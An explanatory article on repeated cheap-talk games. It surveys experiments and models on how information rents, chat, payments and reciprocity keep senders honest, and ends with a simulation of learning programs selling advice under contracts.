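With a continuation probability of 0.75, the threat of babbling can keep the sender honest only if the receiver also rewards honesty. If she invests nothing after an honest "bad", the sender would do better to lie, take $3 and accept babbling from then on. If she invests partially, she gives up $1 and he gets $1. Wilson and Vespa call this reward, which takes the form of a decision instead of money, an information rent.

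They also prove a more general result for a sender who wants a higher decision in every state. If decisions can vary continuously and the sender does not like risk, no amount of patience makes the threat of babbling enough to keep him honest unless the receiver gives him something in return. Babbling gives him a steady decision at least as high as the average under honesty, so he loses nothing by provoking it.

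#### Why most pairs failed

In the last eight games, senders who kept the same partner admitted a bad state 26 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for those who changed partners after every round. The difference is not statistically clear.

The low figure among strangers suggests that repetition did not cause the dishonesty. The conflict in this game is more severe than in most one-shot experiments because the sender wants the same decision in both states and the receiver has a safe choice that makes advice less necessary.

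Some senders did try to cooperate. Honesty in lasting pairs was 40 per cent in the first round and then fell. By fitting strategies to each group's choices, Wilson and Vespa estimated that about 24 per cent of senders started honestly and stayed honest only if the receiver paid the rent. Only 8 per cent of receivers used the matching strategy, while 14 per cent followed honest advice without paying for it. Most of the other senders and receivers behaved as if messages carried no information.

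The senders who admitted a bad state in the first round earned less over the game than those who lied, by about 4 per cent in lasting pairs and about 42 per cent among strangers.

### What helped pairs to cooperate

Wilson and Vespa ran several variations in which pairs stayed together. The results below cover all rounds of the last eight games, and the figures for strangers are regression estimates.

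| Treatment | Sender admits a bad state | Receiver invests fully when advised to |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 17% | 22% |
| Lasting pairs | 26% | 25% |
| Receiver also sees what the sender would have said in the other state | 32% | 30% |
| Changed payoffs, version 2 | 52% | 54% |
| Receiver can pay the sender | 57% | 47% |
| Changed payoffs, version 1 | 61% | 60% |
| Pairs can chat before the game | 80% | 83% |

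Chat helped most. The pairs who would later be able to chat played their first 12 games without it and behaved like the other lasting pairs. From the 13th game, they could write freely to each other before the first round, and honesty rose sharply.

Most pairs used the chat to agree on a division of the gains. Two people independently read the conversations and agreed that about 77 per cent mentioned the rent arrangement, in which the sender is honest and the receiver invests partially after "bad". Only 7 per cent mentioned honesty without a rent. Some pairs proposed that the receiver alternate between full investment and none whenever the sender admitted a bad state, which would give the sender $1.50 on average for honesty.

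Pairs who mentioned the rent arrangement were about 50 percentage points more likely to invest fully in every good round. Because pairs chose what to write about, some of this difference may come from the kinds of pairs that mentioned the arrangement rather than from what they agreed.

Only 7 per cent of the conversations about the rent arrangement mentioned a punishment for breaking it. Pairs also could not chat again after a lie, when Kivinen and Kuzmics would expect them to renegotiate. The high level of honesty in this treatment therefore does not show that people would carry out a threatened punishment if they could renegotiate instead.

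In one treatment, receivers learned after each round what the sender would have said in the other state, so an honest sender could show his intentions even if the state had been good. Honesty rose by only six points, which fits Wilson and Vespa's view that the main obstacle was disagreement over the gains.

In the two treatments with changed payoffs, neither player could punish the other more harshly than by returning to babbling. Senders were honest more than half the time, although receivers usually invested nothing after "bad" and so paid no rent.

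#### Paying for honest reports

When receivers could pay senders directly, honesty about bad states rose from 26 to 57 per cent. Receivers invested nothing after 87 per cent of "bad" reports, compared with 56 per cent when they could not pay, and many rewarded the sender with money instead.

Cash does not obviously expand what a pair can achieve in this game, because partial investment after an honest "bad" already moves a dollar from the receiver to the sender without reducing their joint payoff. But a receiver who distrusts the sender also invests partially, so the sender cannot tell whether the receiver is rewarding or ignoring him. A payment is easier to recognise as a reward, which may be why it helped.

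The effect was weaker than that of chat, and receivers became less generous with experience. The share of receivers whose choices fitted a strategy of rewarding honesty, with money or partial investment, fell from 57 per cent in the first 12 games to 35 per cent in the last eight. Each treatment had only three sessions.

This treatment supports the idea that voluntary payments can sustain honest advice in a lasting relationship, but the payments go in the opposite direction from those that make a report credible in Kolotilin and Li's model. The game also doesn't meet that model's assumptions, because the sender's preferred decision is the same in every state.

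### Honesty as a gift

A receiver might reward honest advice out of gratitude, without considering future meetings. *Communication as Gift-Exchange* (Le Quement and Patel, 2018) shows how this could work between two people who meet only once.

In their model, each player cares about their own material payoff and also wants to be kind to someone who is kind and unkind to someone who is unkind. The sender's kindness to the receiver is the payoff he gives her minus the average of the best and worst payoffs he could give her without wasting anything. They measure her kindness to him in the same way. Each player's payoff includes the product of the two players' kindness multiplied by a number γ, where a higher γ means a stronger concern for reciprocity.

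Suppose the state is low or high with equal probability, and each player's loss is the distance between the decision and the one they prefer. Both prefer a decision of 0 in the low state. In the high state, the receiver prefers 1 and the sender prefers 0.2.

Two selfish players cannot communicate honestly here. When the state is high, the sender lies and says "low", because the receiver then chooses 0, which is only 0.2 away from what he wants. If he told the truth, she would choose 1, which is 0.8 away.

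Now let γ be 4.5. An honest exchange is then possible:

1. The sender admits that the state is high.
2. The receiver chooses about 0.44 instead of 1.
3. The decision is 0.24 away from what he wants, slightly further than if he had lied. He accepts this small loss because she has been kind to him.
4. She makes her much larger concession because his honesty cost him something and helped her.

In this example, honest exchange works only if γ is at least 4 and below 5. Below 4, the receiver concedes too little. At 5 or above, she would concede so much that honesty would serve the sender's own interest. Honesty would then no longer be a kindness, so she would have no reason to reward it and would go back to choosing 1.

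A larger conflict of interest can make the exchange easier to sustain. If the sender wanted 0.4 in the high state, closer to the receiver's favourite, no value of γ would sustain it, because any concession large enough to count as kind would already make honesty serve his own interest. Le Quement and Patel find more generally that greater concern for reciprocity can destroy honest communication and that greater conflict can help it.

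#### Telling gratitude from self-interest

An experiment could test for reciprocity by letting the receiver voluntarily pay the sender after a complete report. A selfish receiver would keep her money if the two were strangers meeting only once, so a payment would suggest reciprocity. A payment from the sender before the decision would be less informative, because a selfish sender may also pay to make his report credible.

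Wilson and Vespa allowed payments only in lasting pairs. Repeating that treatment with strangers would show how much honesty people will pay for when they don't expect to interact again. If lasting pairs did better than strangers, and better still when the relationship was more likely to continue, that would suggest the difference comes from the value of the relationship.

Announcing in advance which round is last would also help distinguish gratitude from self-interest. Because talk conveys nothing in a single round of this game, selfish players should not cooperate in the last round, and therefore should not cooperate in earlier rounds either. Grateful players could still be honest and pay in the last round. An experimenter could also let a computer set some payments at random, because a sender has no reason to be grateful for a payment the receiver did not choose.

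Senders paired with strangers rarely admitted a bad state, although receivers advised not to invest made a partial investment about 42 per cent of the time. A sender whose last partner had rewarded him was no more honest with the next one. In lasting pairs, however, senders were about 21 percentage points more likely to admit a bad state after the receiver had treated them well in the previous round. Their honesty could reflect hope of further rewards or gratitude towards that receiver, since lasting pairs allow both.

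Partial investment in this game is not kind by Le Quement and Patel's measure. After an honest "bad", the receiver could give the sender anything from $0 to $3 without waste, and partial investment gives the sender $1, less than the average of $1.50. Their form of reciprocity therefore does not explain why the rent arrangement worked. A sender might still see the $1 as generous if he compared it with the $0 he would get from a selfish receiver.

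### When the sender names a price

Advisers may also sell their reports. *Can there be a market for cheap-talk information?* (2016) describes experiments in which sellers could falsify what they sold. The reports were so poor that buyers gradually stopped paying for them and the market collapsed. Dislike of lying makes free talk informative in many one-shot experiments, but it was not enough to sustain this market.

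Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, simulate the sale of advice between learning programs. The sender offers a contract stating how often it will give the advice that is best for the receiver and what share of the receiver's earnings it will take in return. The terms are enforced automatically if the receiver accepts, and a receiver that refuses gets no advice. The simulations therefore show how learning programs set prices under binding contracts, but they do not test voluntary payment.

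In the main simulation, the receiver moves around a grid of 100 squares collecting apples and diamonds. It earns rewards only for apples, while the sender may value apples, diamonds or both. The sender sees the whole grid, and the receiver sees about 10 per cent of it in one version and about half in another. Both are programs that learn by trial and error over 2,000 episodes.

The table shows average rewards per episode when the receiver sees little.

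| What the sender values | Advice | Sender | Receiver | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only apples, like the receiver | Free | 53.7 | 53.7 | 107.4 |
| | Priced | 78.5 | 6.3 | 84.8 |
| Apples and diamonds equally | Free | 49.5 | 33.2 | 82.8 |
| | Priced | 69.3 | 5.5 | 74.8 |
| Only diamonds | Free | 47.7 | −6.3 | 41.4 |
| | Priced | 34.8 | −3.4 | 31.4 |

When the two programs had similar interests, the sender learned to give useful advice and charge at least 80 per cent of the receiver's earnings for it. The receiver still did better than the −20.8 it averaged alone. A receiver that could see half the grid needed the advice less and kept more of its earnings.

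Charging for advice lowered the combined reward in every case that Sreenivas and Larson report, including those where the receiver saw more. Payments between the two cancel out in the combined reward, so the receiver must have collected less. Refused offers may explain part of the loss, because a receiver that turned down a contract had to search alone.

When the sender valued only diamonds and the receiver saw little, the sender did worse with priced advice than with free advice. It could have avoided this loss by setting the price at zero in every episode, so the programs did not find the best contract, even though they could rely on every promise.
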